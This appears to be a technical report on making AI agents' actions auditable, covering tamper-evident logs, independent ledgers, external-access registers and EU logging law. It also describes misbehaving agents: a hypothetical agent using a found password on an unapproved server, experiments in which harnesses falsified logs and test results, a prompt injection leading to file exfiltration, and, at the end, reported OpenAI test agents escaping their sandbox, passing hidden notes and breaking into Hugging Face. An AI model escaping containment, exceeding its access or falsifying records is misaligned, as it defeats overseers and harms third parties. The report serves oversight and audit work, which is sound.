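A digital signature on each entry prevents this if the person doesn't have the signing key. But the freight company has the key, so it could sign the new version. An outside checkpoint makes that change detectable. If the company sent the latest hash, 20fa, to the broker at 02:05 that night, a rewritten log ending in 51c6 won't match it.

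Suppose the harness never wrote entry 2. The log contains a login and an installation, the hashes and signatures are correct, and the checkpoint matches. The broker has good evidence that nobody changed the log after 02:05, but no evidence that it was complete at 02:05.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each layer of protection adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Storing a combined hash for each batch of entries caught all ten. Neither method caught a fork, in which an operator keeps two consistent versions of a log and shows them to different people. Publishing the batch hashes outside the operator's control exposed every fork. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists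 completeness as a non-goal, and the recorder doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

### Claims that records can settle

The freight company might tell the broker that its agent "only logs in with approval". That doesn't specify what counts as approval, which months it covers or which records would reveal a violation. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable only if four things are settled before anyone reaches a verdict:

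- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records required, which the auditor must be able to get from named writers
- the rule for deciding

They adapted this from professional auditing, where auditors check before taking a job that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Article 12 of the EU AI Act is less specific. It will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system, but it doesn't state which records would settle a given claim.

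Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that even one action broke the policy. It is supported if every recorded action complied and there is evidence that the records captured every action. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The freight company could restate its claim as follows: every login the reporting agent made to the broker's machine in November had a grant that a named employee approved beforehand, as version 2 of the company's access policy requires. The harness writes the agent's log, the company's authorization server writes the grant log, and the network team's gateway writes a third log. The disagreements below adapt an email example by Zhao and colleagues.

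| Date | Agent's log | Grant log | Gateway log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 3 | Login under grant 4418 | Grant 4418, approved two minutes earlier | SSH connection | Complied |
| November 9 | Login after a "yes" in the agent's own window | No grant | SSH connection | Broke the policy |
| November 17 | Login with no grant number | Entries lost in a storage move | SSH connection | Undecidable |
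| November 24 | Nothing | No grant | SSH connection | Undecidable |

The login on November 9 alone contradicts the claim for the whole month, because a click in the agent's window isn't a grant. This conclusion depends on the grant log being complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, a real grant may be missing from the log, which is why the login on November 17 can't be decided.

The November 24 connection came from the rented host, which also runs the nightly file delivery. The agent may have logged in without the harness recording it, the delivery script may have retried, or an employee may have used the host. The broker's SSH log could show which key opened the session, but that would identify the agent only if the agent and the script use different keys.

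### Why the agent's log isn't enough

Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent's own log can never support a claim like this one. They call a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones. Their same-records lemma concerns two possible histories of November that leave identical records, even though the claim is true in one and false in the other.

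The rule uses only the records, so it must return the same verdict for both histories. The claim is true in one history and false in the other, so either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong for one of them. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

Suppose the auditor has a complete grant log but relies on the agent's log to know which logins took place, and every login listed there has a grant. If the harness had left out a login that had no grant, the records would be the same, so the auditor can't tell from them whether every login had a grant. Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints don't help, because they cover only what the harness wrote.

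Zhao and colleagues draw three conditions from this, and a claim can't be supported unless the evidence meets all those that apply to it:

1. **Coverage.** There must be evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. The gateway log can provide it if every connection from the host has to pass through the gateway.
2. **Authorisation of the details.** Independent records must show that a person approved the details that the policy cares about. If the policy also required approval of the update file, a grant naming only the machine wouldn't be enough. The gateway couldn't show which file went through the encrypted connection either, so the program that installs updates on the broker's machine would have to log the file's hash.
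3. **Completeness.** The auditor must test whether the log is complete, separately from whether anyone has altered it.

Current drafts don't fully meet the second condition. The minimum audit fields in AIMS, the IETF's draft on agent identity, include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient.

The proofs assume that independent writers record accurately and that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. If the agent's side could invent actions, more histories would be consistent with a given log, so it would be no easier for the log to support a claim. A contradiction that rests on the agent's own entry would be weaker, since that entry might be false. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested how well auditors can apply the method. Even perfect records wouldn't show what the approving employee understood.

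### Testing records against an outside ledger

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other thirteen didn't have even that. A language model read the source code and had to quote the lines behind each verdict. A second company's model also found that no framework passed. Claude Code wasn't included because its source isn't public.

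The researchers then gave Aider, a coding harness, a hash chain and made it write false logs. In 14 runs Aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Logs can also have gaps without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one involving rejected calls, left gaps in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The harness never ran the missing calls, so the logs omitted only attempts, but an investigator would still want to know what an agent tried to do.

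Careful reading does not reliably reveal altered logs. The researchers made one change in each of 115 logs and asked three models and a panel of people to identify the altered logs.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The researchers had refined the changes until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, couldn't pick out the altered one more often than chance, so clumsier tampering would be easier to notice. The same three models identified the coding fault correctly in 74% to 91% of runs, so harness logs are useful for debugging even when they are poor proof.

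The alternative was a ledger kept by a separate process that the harness couldn't write to. It recorded every request and reply between the harness and the model, and, between the harness and its working environment, every program started and every file changed. The researchers then compared the ledger with the harness log. Anything in the ledger but missing from the log was an omission, and anything in the log with no match in the ledger was a fabrication or a rewrite.

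The strictest test used comparison rules that were fixed before 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. It flagged 15 of those unaltered logs for omissions, but these were real gaps in what SWE-agent had logged.

In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions chosen in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms came from a harmless case that the exemptions didn't cover for every log format. After the researchers extended the exemptions, only one false alarm remained. An operator setting up a similar comparison will probably need to tune the exemptions too.

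Recording at two points also proved useful. In 14 runs, the researchers made the harness change failing test results to passing ones before the model or the log received them. The model side of the ledger stored the false results. The environment side stored the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to insert fabrications that would go unnoticed. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded. A stricter rule, which let each ledger entry support only one log entry, caught all 50 attempts in the next round but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

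These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a sandbox, and the strictest test used only three harnesses. In that test, the sandbox blocked every outside connection except the one to the model, so the logs contained no successful contact with any other server. The ledger also didn't cover commands run on a remote machine. The study is strong evidence that comparing two records works when the second is nearly complete, but the freight company's main difficulty is getting a second record that complete.

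The study also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. To check this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the strictest test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. An operator could do the same if its provider keeps copies and will share them.

### Where a second writer can sit

For remote work, an operator has four main places to get a second record.

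| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Destination, time and amount of data; web requests if it decrypts them | Commands inside SSH, tools that run on another company's servers, traffic by any other route |
| Jump host that ends the SSH session | Commands and the output they return | What a script does without printing it, jobs that run after logout, logins that avoid the jump host |
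| Kernel of the rented host | Programs started, files opened and connections made there | What happens on the broker's machine |
| Receiving server | Logins, commands and changes there, if its owner logs them | Contacts with other servers |

The gateway is usually the easiest to set up and gives the best evidence of which servers the host contacted. A jump host is better for the broker's machine, but its recording can miss what a script does. If the agent runs `update.sh`, the recording contains only that line and whatever the script prints, so it may not show a deletion inside the script.

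Programs send requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and make connections. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a logger that monitors these requests and follows every program the agent starts. It could therefore record the connections made by the charting package's installation script. It also captures the model's decrypted messages and links them to the actions that follow. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server, and the logger captured the whole sequence. Across three coding tasks, the logger slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

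A kernel logger needs careful setup. Pirch and colleagues warn that a monitor attached to one process can miss programs that run in Docker containers, because Docker's own service starts them. An agent with administrator rights might also be able to stop the logger, so the host should send entries to another machine as they are written. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a kernel-level record with built-in tamper evidence, which Linux's standard audit system lacks. Its basic version protects against an untrusted agent, and the paper suggests adding trusted hardware to protect against someone who controls the machine.

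The receiving server is the best witness to what happened there. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that servers issue signed receipts, using a protocol called Sello. Suppose the broker offered a web service that supported it:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains the freight company's public encryption key.
2. The broker's service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
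3. It writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the freight company can read it, signs it with the broker's key, and sends it to a public append-only log.

The agent can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the broker's key. In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, excluding the time to send it over a network. This delay would be negligible for most services.

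But a receipt exists only if the agent contacts a participating server, and Figuera reports that no services have adopted the protocol. A public log holding twenty receipts could also return only ten, and all ten would pass every check. A service that colludes with the people running the agent could sign false receipts. The charting package's server couldn't issue a receipt for an anonymous download, because it would have no token identifying the encryption key to use. For now, the broker could serve much of the same purpose by sending the freight company a copy of its SSH and installation logs after each run.

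Which records are enough also depends on who has to be convinced. The gateway, the jump host and the rented host's kernel log all belong to the freight company. They protect the company against a faulty agent or harness, but the broker still has to trust the company's staff. The freight company has the same problem with the broker's log, since a broker employee could have deleted the file. If the two companies' records agree, a third party has good reason to believe them, because the companies have opposing interests in the dispute.

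### Comparing the logs in both directions

Someone has to compare the second record with the first. For the charting download, the company would look for a harness entry matching each gateway connection. Connections without one would show which servers the installation script contacted on its own. The company would also look for a gateway connection matching each harness entry that should have produced one. A missing connection could mean that the tool ran on Anthropic's servers, that the connection never happened, or that traffic left by a route the company didn't know about.

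The logs need to record outcomes as well as requests. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions and found that 40 of 3,548 requested file changes never succeeded. A log of requests alone would make those 40 changes look completed. The freight company's log could mislead in the same way if it listed a download without recording that the gateway had refused it.

Entries in different logs also need a shared identifier. Matching them by time and destination works for one agent, but twenty agents on the same host may contact the same server within a second. For logins to the broker's machine, the serial number in a short-lived SSH certificate works as the identifier, because it can appear in the grant log, the harness log and the broker's SSH log.

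### Attested hardware and public ledgers

The broker might accept the freight company's own log if it could verify which software wrote the log. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the hardware can also produce proof, called remote attestation, that specific, unmodified code is running there. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to show that an agent's response passed through a known open-source program, while the agent stays private. If that program were a logger, the broker could read its code and check that it had no rule for leaving out deletions.

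Bodea, Misono and colleagues built a fuller system called Omega, described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025). Its agents have no direct network access, so their outside calls go through a protected platform that applies rules and writes a tamper-evident log. This addresses missing entries as well as altered ones, at least for calls made through the platform.

Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, though Omega can reuse many of these results. Checking each input and output took about 0.2 seconds. Each step of an agent's work took on average 7% longer than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers. The tested prototype lacked some of the isolation in the design, which Bodea and colleagues expect to add very little delay. Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets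 from the hardware's behaviour. It also can't attest to what the broker's machine did with a command.

Public ledgers deal with a different worry, that someone will rewrite the log later. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish each batch's hash on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party controls. Smaller batches leave less time for an intruder to change entries before publication, but cost more. These are their estimates for 100,000 events, at one event per second:

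| Events per batch | Time before publication | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar figures will vary because they combine computing work measured on a test network with assumed prices. On the local machine, the full system took about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log.

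Few operators need a blockchain, even though the cheaper network is affordable. It is most useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone neutral to hold the hashes. The freight company and the broker already know each other and could email each other a hash every night, or pay a timestamping service. Any of these methods would expose later edits, but not a login that the harness never recorded.

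### When the log becomes the risk

Keeping a full log of an agent's work can be dangerous. Khan and K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records, across 16 of their 45 sessions. Not every match was a real secret, but 208 were high-confidence and involved five different access tokens. Anyone who could read those logs might have been able to use the accounts tied to those tokens.

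Tamper evidence makes the privacy problem worse. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that tamper-evident logs gather regulated personal data in the part of a system where deletion is hardest, because removing an entry breaks the chain. If the freight company's log contains the names and addresses on customs forms, the company may struggle to delete them when a customer asks.

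Recording everything an agent does may not show who authorised it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history can show that a message was sent without showing who authorised the recipient. It recommends limits on who may read logs and how long they are kept, and a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires.

A log can store hashes in place of content. The ledger built by Khan and K S stores no content and takes up 20% as much space as the raw records. It contained none of the credential-like strings found in those records. But the hash of an update file is useful only if someone kept the file to compare it with. Someone could also recover short content, such as a phone number, from its hash by trying every possibility, unless the logger mixes in a secret value.

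Encryption keeps the content available without exposing it to every reader. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an operator can show an auditor some entries without revealing the rest. Destroying an old entry's key makes it unreadable without breaking the chain, though it isn't clear that this would satisfy privacy law everywhere. Because the operator holds the keys, it also controls whether anyone can read the evidence, even when its own conduct is in dispute. The broker could require that a third party hold a copy of the keys for an agreed period.

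The objection is strongest against harness logs, which collect prompts, files and command output whether or not anyone will need them. A second writer can record much less. Checking the November claim requires only the time, source and destination of each connection from the gateway, and the approver, machine and period of validity from the grant log. To find out who deleted the customs file, the broker needs a log of logins and file changes on its own machine, but that log can leave out the files' contents.

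## What a register of external access should contain

A register of external access has one entry for each external server and purpose. The entry records who agreed to the access, and a named person keeps it up to date. If the freight company's managing director wanted to know which external servers its agents use and who agreed to each one, she or he could find both in the register. The gateway log shows which servers the agents use, but that information is spread over thousands of lines, and the log doesn't record who agreed. It has one entry for each event, and nobody should edit it afterwards.

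The register and the logs should refer to each other. The company can number its register entries and include those numbers in the logs. OpenShell prints the name of the matching policy on every log line about a permitted connection, so naming the policy `reg_031_charting_package` puts the register number in the record of each download. For SSH, the number can go in the certificate's label, which the broker's machine logs at login. A refused connection matches no policy, so someone has to match it to a register entry by host name. Each register entry should also list the logs that hold its evidence, who keeps them and when they will be deleted.

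No standard or law discussed here requires operators to keep a register of their agents' external access. AIMS, the IETF draft on agent identity, requires log entries, and the EU AI Act will require them for some systems. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, deployment method and declared capabilities, according to the Singapore Consensus report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). That platform would list agents but not the servers they contact. An operator who wants a register of external access has to assemble it from rules written for other purposes.

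### What the agent drafts supply

In AIMS, Kasselman and colleagues require a record of each authorization decision and of any later remedy, with at least seven fields:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the decision
- the time, and an identifier that links related records
- any assessment of the agent's software or risk that influenced the decision
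- any revocation or other remedy, and its cause

These fields omit the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. Zhao and colleagues note that guidance from OWASP, a non-profit security group, recommends logging such details, and they suggest adding them to the AIMS minimum. The seven fields also omit the purpose of the access and any contact at the server's owner. Because the records cover authorization decisions, a download from a server that doesn't require authorization may leave no record.

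AIMS doesn't define a format for these records. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes one called a permit, which his company, Keel API, has published with open-source software. A permit is a signed record of a decision to allow, deny or challenge an action, made before the action takes place. It can still be verified long after the ten-minute access token has expired. It contains a hash of the request's body, so an investigator who has the request can check that its body is the one the server approved. The hash doesn't cover the request's method or address, so for the charting download, which is a GET request with no body, it wouldn't show which file the agent fetched. Munoz suggests adding a signature over the whole request where this matters.

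A permit still comes from one party. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, have the user's software, the agent and the external service each record their own part, with a shared identifier to link the records. They distinguish four types, which would look like this for the update on the broker's machine:

| Type of record | What it would contain |
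|---|---|
| Interaction | The employee's instruction to update the reporting tool |
| Delegation | The authority the employee passed to the agent, and its limits |
| Authorization transition | The issue of grant 4418, and its expiry ten minutes later |
| Action | The installation, as the broker's machine observed it |

The third type of record is the most useful addition to a register because permissions change over time. An investigator can put these records in order to work out what the agent was allowed to do at any given minute. A field that holds only the current permission would lose that history.

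Both proposals are drafts from May 2026, and such drafts lapse after six months unless someone updates them. They are useful as lists of ideas, but an operator shouldn't expect suppliers to support either one.

### What older rules supply

Three older sets of rules require organisations to document their outside connections. US federal agencies must use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Article 30 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires many organisations to record how they use personal data.

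| Rule | One record for each | Worth copying | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 on audit records | Event | Type, time, place, source, outcome and the identities involved | Purpose and permission |
| SP 800-53 on information exchange | Agreed exchange between systems | A written agreement, each side's responsibilities, regular review | Contacts that nobody agreed in advance |
| SP 800-53 on exceptions to traffic rules | Exception | The business need, how long it will last, removal when it ends | The server owner's permission |
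| DORA | Contract | The supplier's identity, the function it supports, dates, subcontractors | Servers used without a contract |
| GDPR Article 30 | Kind of processing | Purposes, types of data and recipient, transfers abroad, deletion times | Individual servers, and data that isn't about people |

The NIST rule on traffic exceptions comes closest to what an operator of agents needs. It applies to links with outside telecommunications services, and it addresses the growth of allowlists by requiring somebody to state why each exception exists and for how long. DORA's register is much more detailed about suppliers, but the charting package's server wouldn't appear in it because the company has no contract with whoever runs it.

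### The fields, filled in

The next table combines these sources into a register format and shows two of the freight company's entries as they might look on the evening of November 3, after the update. The last column gives the source of each value, so that a reader who doubts an entry can see who supplied the information.

| Field | Entry 032: the broker's machine | Entry 031: the charting package | Where the value comes from |
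|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | `ssh.broker.example`, port 22, account `freight-reports` | `charts.example.com`, port 443 | Gateway log |
| Verified identity | Host key fingerprint, confirmed by telephone on October 30 | Web certificate, checked at each connection | IT manager; gateway |
| Owner and contact | The broker's administrator, with a night-time number | The charting project's security address | IT manager |
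| Purpose | Install version 2.1 of the reporting tool | Download one package for that update | IT manager |
| Owner's permission | Given by telephone on October 30 and confirmed by email | Public download, no login | Broker's email; project's website |
| Company's permission | Grant 4418, for ten minutes and one command | Gateway rule 031, read-only | Authorization server; gateway policy |
| Approver | IT manager, two minutes before the login | IT manager, October 30 | Grant log; register history |
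| Agent and model | `report-updater` 3.2, with the model's exact version | The same | Harness log |
| First and last contact | November 3; November 3 | November 3; November 3 | Gateway log |
| Data sent | The update file, identified by its hash | The download request only | Harness log; gateway log |
| Changes made | Version 2.1 installed, according to the harness; broker's log not yet received | None known | Harness log; broker's log when it arrives |
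| Other evidence | Broker's SSH log, until May 3 | None | The broker |
| Expiry and review | Closes on December 1 unless renewed | Review on February 1 | IT manager |

Without a separate field for the owner's permission, entry 032 would look complete even if nobody had telephoned the broker.

Whoever sets up a new host can copy the broker's fingerprint from the second row and have the program refuse any other key.

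AIMS has no field for the model's version, so two runs under the same agent identifier could use different models, which may behave quite differently. Bengio and colleagues say organisations that deploy agents should renew an agent's credentials when its underlying model changes. Someone could also review the agent's register entries when a new version appears in the harness log, at least the entries that let the agent change another company's machine.

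Under "Changes made", the entry states that the broker's log is missing, because writing "none" or giving only the harness's account would hide the gap. Kuehlewind and Birkholz likewise consider it worth recording when there is no proof of what software was running.

A register should identify credentials without containing them. AIMS recommends the same for logs, which should hold an access token's identifier or hash, never the token itself. The old delivery key would have its own entry, listing its use for nightly file deliveries, its fingerprint, and its ability to run any command on the broker's machine. Anyone reviewing that entry would have good reason to ask the broker to restrict the key.

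The main practical objection is that inventories go out of date, because people add servers in a hurry and don't come back to record why. Software can reduce the work by copying the dates, versions and grant numbers from the logs, which leaves people to fill in the purpose, the owner's contact details and permission, and the review date. The company can also generate the gateway's allowlist from the register's approved entries, so that a server stays blocked until it has an approved entry, and deleting the entry removes the rule. But this makes the register a target, because anyone who can edit it can open the gateway, so the agent must not have write access to it.

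### From proposal to closure

An employee proposes entry 032 on October 28, with a destination and a purpose but no permission. The gateway keeps blocking access to the broker's machine. On October 30, the IT manager calls the broker's administrator, who agrees to the update and reads out the host key's fingerprint. The manager approves the entry, which adds the gateway rule. On November 3, the authorization server issues grant 4418, the agent logs in, and software copies the time of first contact from the gateway log. If the host key differs from the one in the entry, the login should fail and someone should call the broker again.

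**A refused attempt.** Before that login, the charting package's installation script tried to send usage statistics to `stats.example.net`, and the gateway refused the connection. The log records this, but the company should also add a register entry with the status "refused", the program that made the attempt and the reason for the decision. The next employee asked to approve that server will then know that a colleague has already turned it down. The script's repeated attempts don't need separate entries. If a program tries hundreds of different server names, one entry with a link to the log should cover them all.

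On November 12, the agent needs a figure for the nightly report and logs in to a shipping line's server with a password it finds on the host. The gateway allows the connection because the company's booking software runs on the same host and uses the same server. The next morning, a comparison of the harness log with the register shows that the register's only entry for the shipping line covers the booking software and doesn't mention the agent.

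Somebody should open a new entry marked "unplanned" and fill in only what the records support. They should take the purpose from the harness log, record the owner's permission as "none found", and leave the approver field empty. The company should also block the agent's access, save the relevant logs before they expire, replace the password, and work out whether it has to tell the shipping line.

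If the shipping line does agree on November 20, the register should show a permission that starts on November 20 and none for November 12. There will be a temptation to approve the earlier access retroactively and change the entry to match. The ordered authorization records that Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe preserve the distinction between the two dates. The company could make backdating detectable by sending a hash of the register to an outside party each night, as it might do with its logs.

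**Closure.** Nobody renews entry 032 on December 1, so the IT manager removes the gateway rule, checks that the certificate authority will no longer sign keys for the account, and asks the broker to look for anything the update left running. The closed entry stays in the register. Any later connection to the broker's machine under grant 4418 or from `report-updater` should raise an alert.

A permit under Munoz's scheme has similar states: evaluated, bound, dispatched, closed, expired and revoked. But a permit covers a single decision, while a register entry can cover hundreds over several years. An entry for nightly report checks would stay open after each night's permit closed.

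### What the law requires operators to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires the logs of a high-risk system to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is on the market and in use. An agent's login to a server that nobody planned for could well count as such a risk or change. But the article doesn't mention servers or outgoing connections, so a company could decide that ordinary downloads fall outside it.

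The law lists what logs must contain for only one class of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that finds a face in a crowd. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German firm that supplies data protection officers, those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

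Article 19 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on companies that use these systems, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial firms keep these logs with the documents that financial regulation already requires.

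The words "under their control" matter for agents because when a tool runs on Anthropic's servers, the operator may never hold the log of what the tool contacted. An operator subject to these rules should ask its suppliers which logs they keep and for how long, and record the answers in the register.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, sets the dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties begin |
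|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The final text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) exempts systems in use before those dates unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Operators often replace an agent's underlying model, and it is debatable whether that counts as a significant change in design. A register that records model versions would at least show when the change took place.

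The freight company's agent probably isn't high-risk, since Annex III doesn't list updating a reporting tool. The company would then have no logging duty under Article 12. Its strongest reason to keep records is that the broker may ask what happened to a file.

The amendment cites late technical standards as one reason companies have had trouble preparing. Two logging standards are close to completion. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers requirements for event logs and a model of the information in them, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. It had reached its final draft by September 2026, Zhao and colleagues report. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It went to national standards bodies for comment in May and was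 under approval in late September.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the two standards as dividing the work of supporting Article 12. The standards' published summaries cover event logging and don't mention a register of destinations. An operator who follows both may therefore have excellent logs but be unable to quickly tell the managing director who approved access to which destination.

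### How detailed the entries should be

The simplest register has one entry for each domain name. It stays short, so people are more likely to read it, and it matches the allowlist. But a single entry for the broker's machine would put file deliveries and software updates under the same permission, which is how the company got into difficulty with the old key.

A register with an entry for every web address would avoid this problem, but it would take too long to maintain. If 20 agents each use 15 servers and every combination has its own entry, the register has 300 entries. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each takes 50 hours.

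A sensible compromise is to open a new entry when the owner, purpose or permission differs. A new IP address for the same server doesn't need one, and agents doing the same job can share an entry that names them all. For research on the open web, one entry can cover all public pages that agents read without logging in or sending confidential data, and the log can hold the individual addresses. A website gets its own entry once an agent logs in, uploads something or changes anything there. Even when only reading pages, an agent can leak data through the web addresses it requests, so the company still needs to monitor the log for shared entries.

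The same disagreement arises over logs. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers record each tool call's parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with the agent's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues want an independent second record to contain only the fields needed to decide a claim. Both can be right, because the two records serve different purposes. Engineers need the detailed log for a few weeks to find faults, while settling a dispute with the broker a year later requires a few reliable facts about one login.

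### How long to keep the records

AIMS lets each operator decide how long to keep records, and the AI Act's six months is only a minimum. Keeping them longer is useful because people often notice damage late. If the broker opens its customs archive once a year, it could discover a missing file long after the freight company has deleted its record of the login.

There are also strong reasons to delete the logs. Detailed logs collect passwords and personal data, and Munoz warns that long-lived identifiers let a reader connect an agent's activities across many records. Keeping logs for five years rather than five weeks also increases the harm if they are stolen.

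The length of time between reviews gives a lower limit:

log retention ≥ time between reviews + time needed to investigate

If the company reviews its entries every three months and needs up to three months to investigate a problem, it should keep the logs for at least six months. If it reviewed entries every six months and kept logs for six months, it would delete the log of an event that happened the day after one review just as the next review began.

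Register entries take up little space and should contain few personal details, so the company can keep them for years after closing them. When it deletes a log, it should note the date in the entry and keep a short extract with the time, destination, grant number and result. It should suspend deletion as soon as a dispute begins. In cases that fall under the EU's AI Office, the amended Act lets the office order a company to retain all the data and documents the office considers necessary to check compliance.

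### Who should be able to see the register

Server owners have the best argument for being allowed to see the register. The broker would immediately notice if an entry wrongly listed software updates as something it had agreed to, when it had agreed only to file deliveries. It could also compare the dates with its own log and find logins that the freight company had missed.

Users also have reason to see the register. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's recommendation that users get a ledger of an agent's actions, which lets them check its work without approving every step. The employee who asked for the update could learn from such a ledger that it involved logging in to another company's machine.

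But a complete register would be useful to an attacker. It shows which outside systems the company can log in to, under which accounts, and whom to impersonate by phone. It would also reveal the company's suppliers and customers to competitors. Bengio and colleagues note that logs can become targets because of the sensitive details they hold, and the same is true of a register, even one without passwords.

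Existing law gives regulators, but not the public, access to such records. Under DORA, a financial firm must show its register of suppliers to its supervisor on request. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give access to the logs it controls to an authority that makes a reasoned request, and the authority must keep them confidential.

The freight company would probably do best to send each server owner its own entries when they open, change or close, and to show the full register only to an auditor or authority bound by confidentiality. The broker would see entry 032 and the one for nightly deliveries but nothing about the shipping line. This wouldn't help an owner whose server is missing from the register, because the company wouldn't know to send it anything. That owner would have to find the agent's access in its own logs.

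## Whether operators' controls held and their logs gave warning in 2026

In several tests in 2026, AI agents acted on outside systems without the owners' consent. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, have each described their own cases. All three kept records that later helped explain what had happened, but the records gave much less warning than they could have, because nobody was reading them at the time or because the people who did read them let the work continue.

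### Four warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, but the agents could install software through an internal service that downloaded packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

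OpenAI's staff had four warnings, three of them before the break-in:

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent swapping notes with other agents through the package service, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the notes or their significance |
| June 27 | An alert about a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
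| July 5 | An alert after the package service had stopped working | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity involving the package service | OpenAI began stopping the tests that afternoon |

The records from late May also included an incident that the team missed. On May 26, agents that did have permission to browse the web for an unrelated research task used exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and wrote files to the site. OpenAI dates the earliest write to 20:04 UTC. It has found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion, but the activity showed that its agents would use credentials they came across.

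The response to the June 27 alert is the hardest to excuse. The monitoring worked, and the responders correctly concluded that agents were using the package service to pass notes and to reach other machines, but they let the run continue. By then the agents had gained administrator access to the service, and OpenAI discovered this only after the service failed on July 4.

Over the next two days, OpenAI closed the route to administrator access that it knew about. The repairs also wiped the agents' notes, though OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Another attempt succeeded at 00:06 on July 8, about a day after testing resumed.

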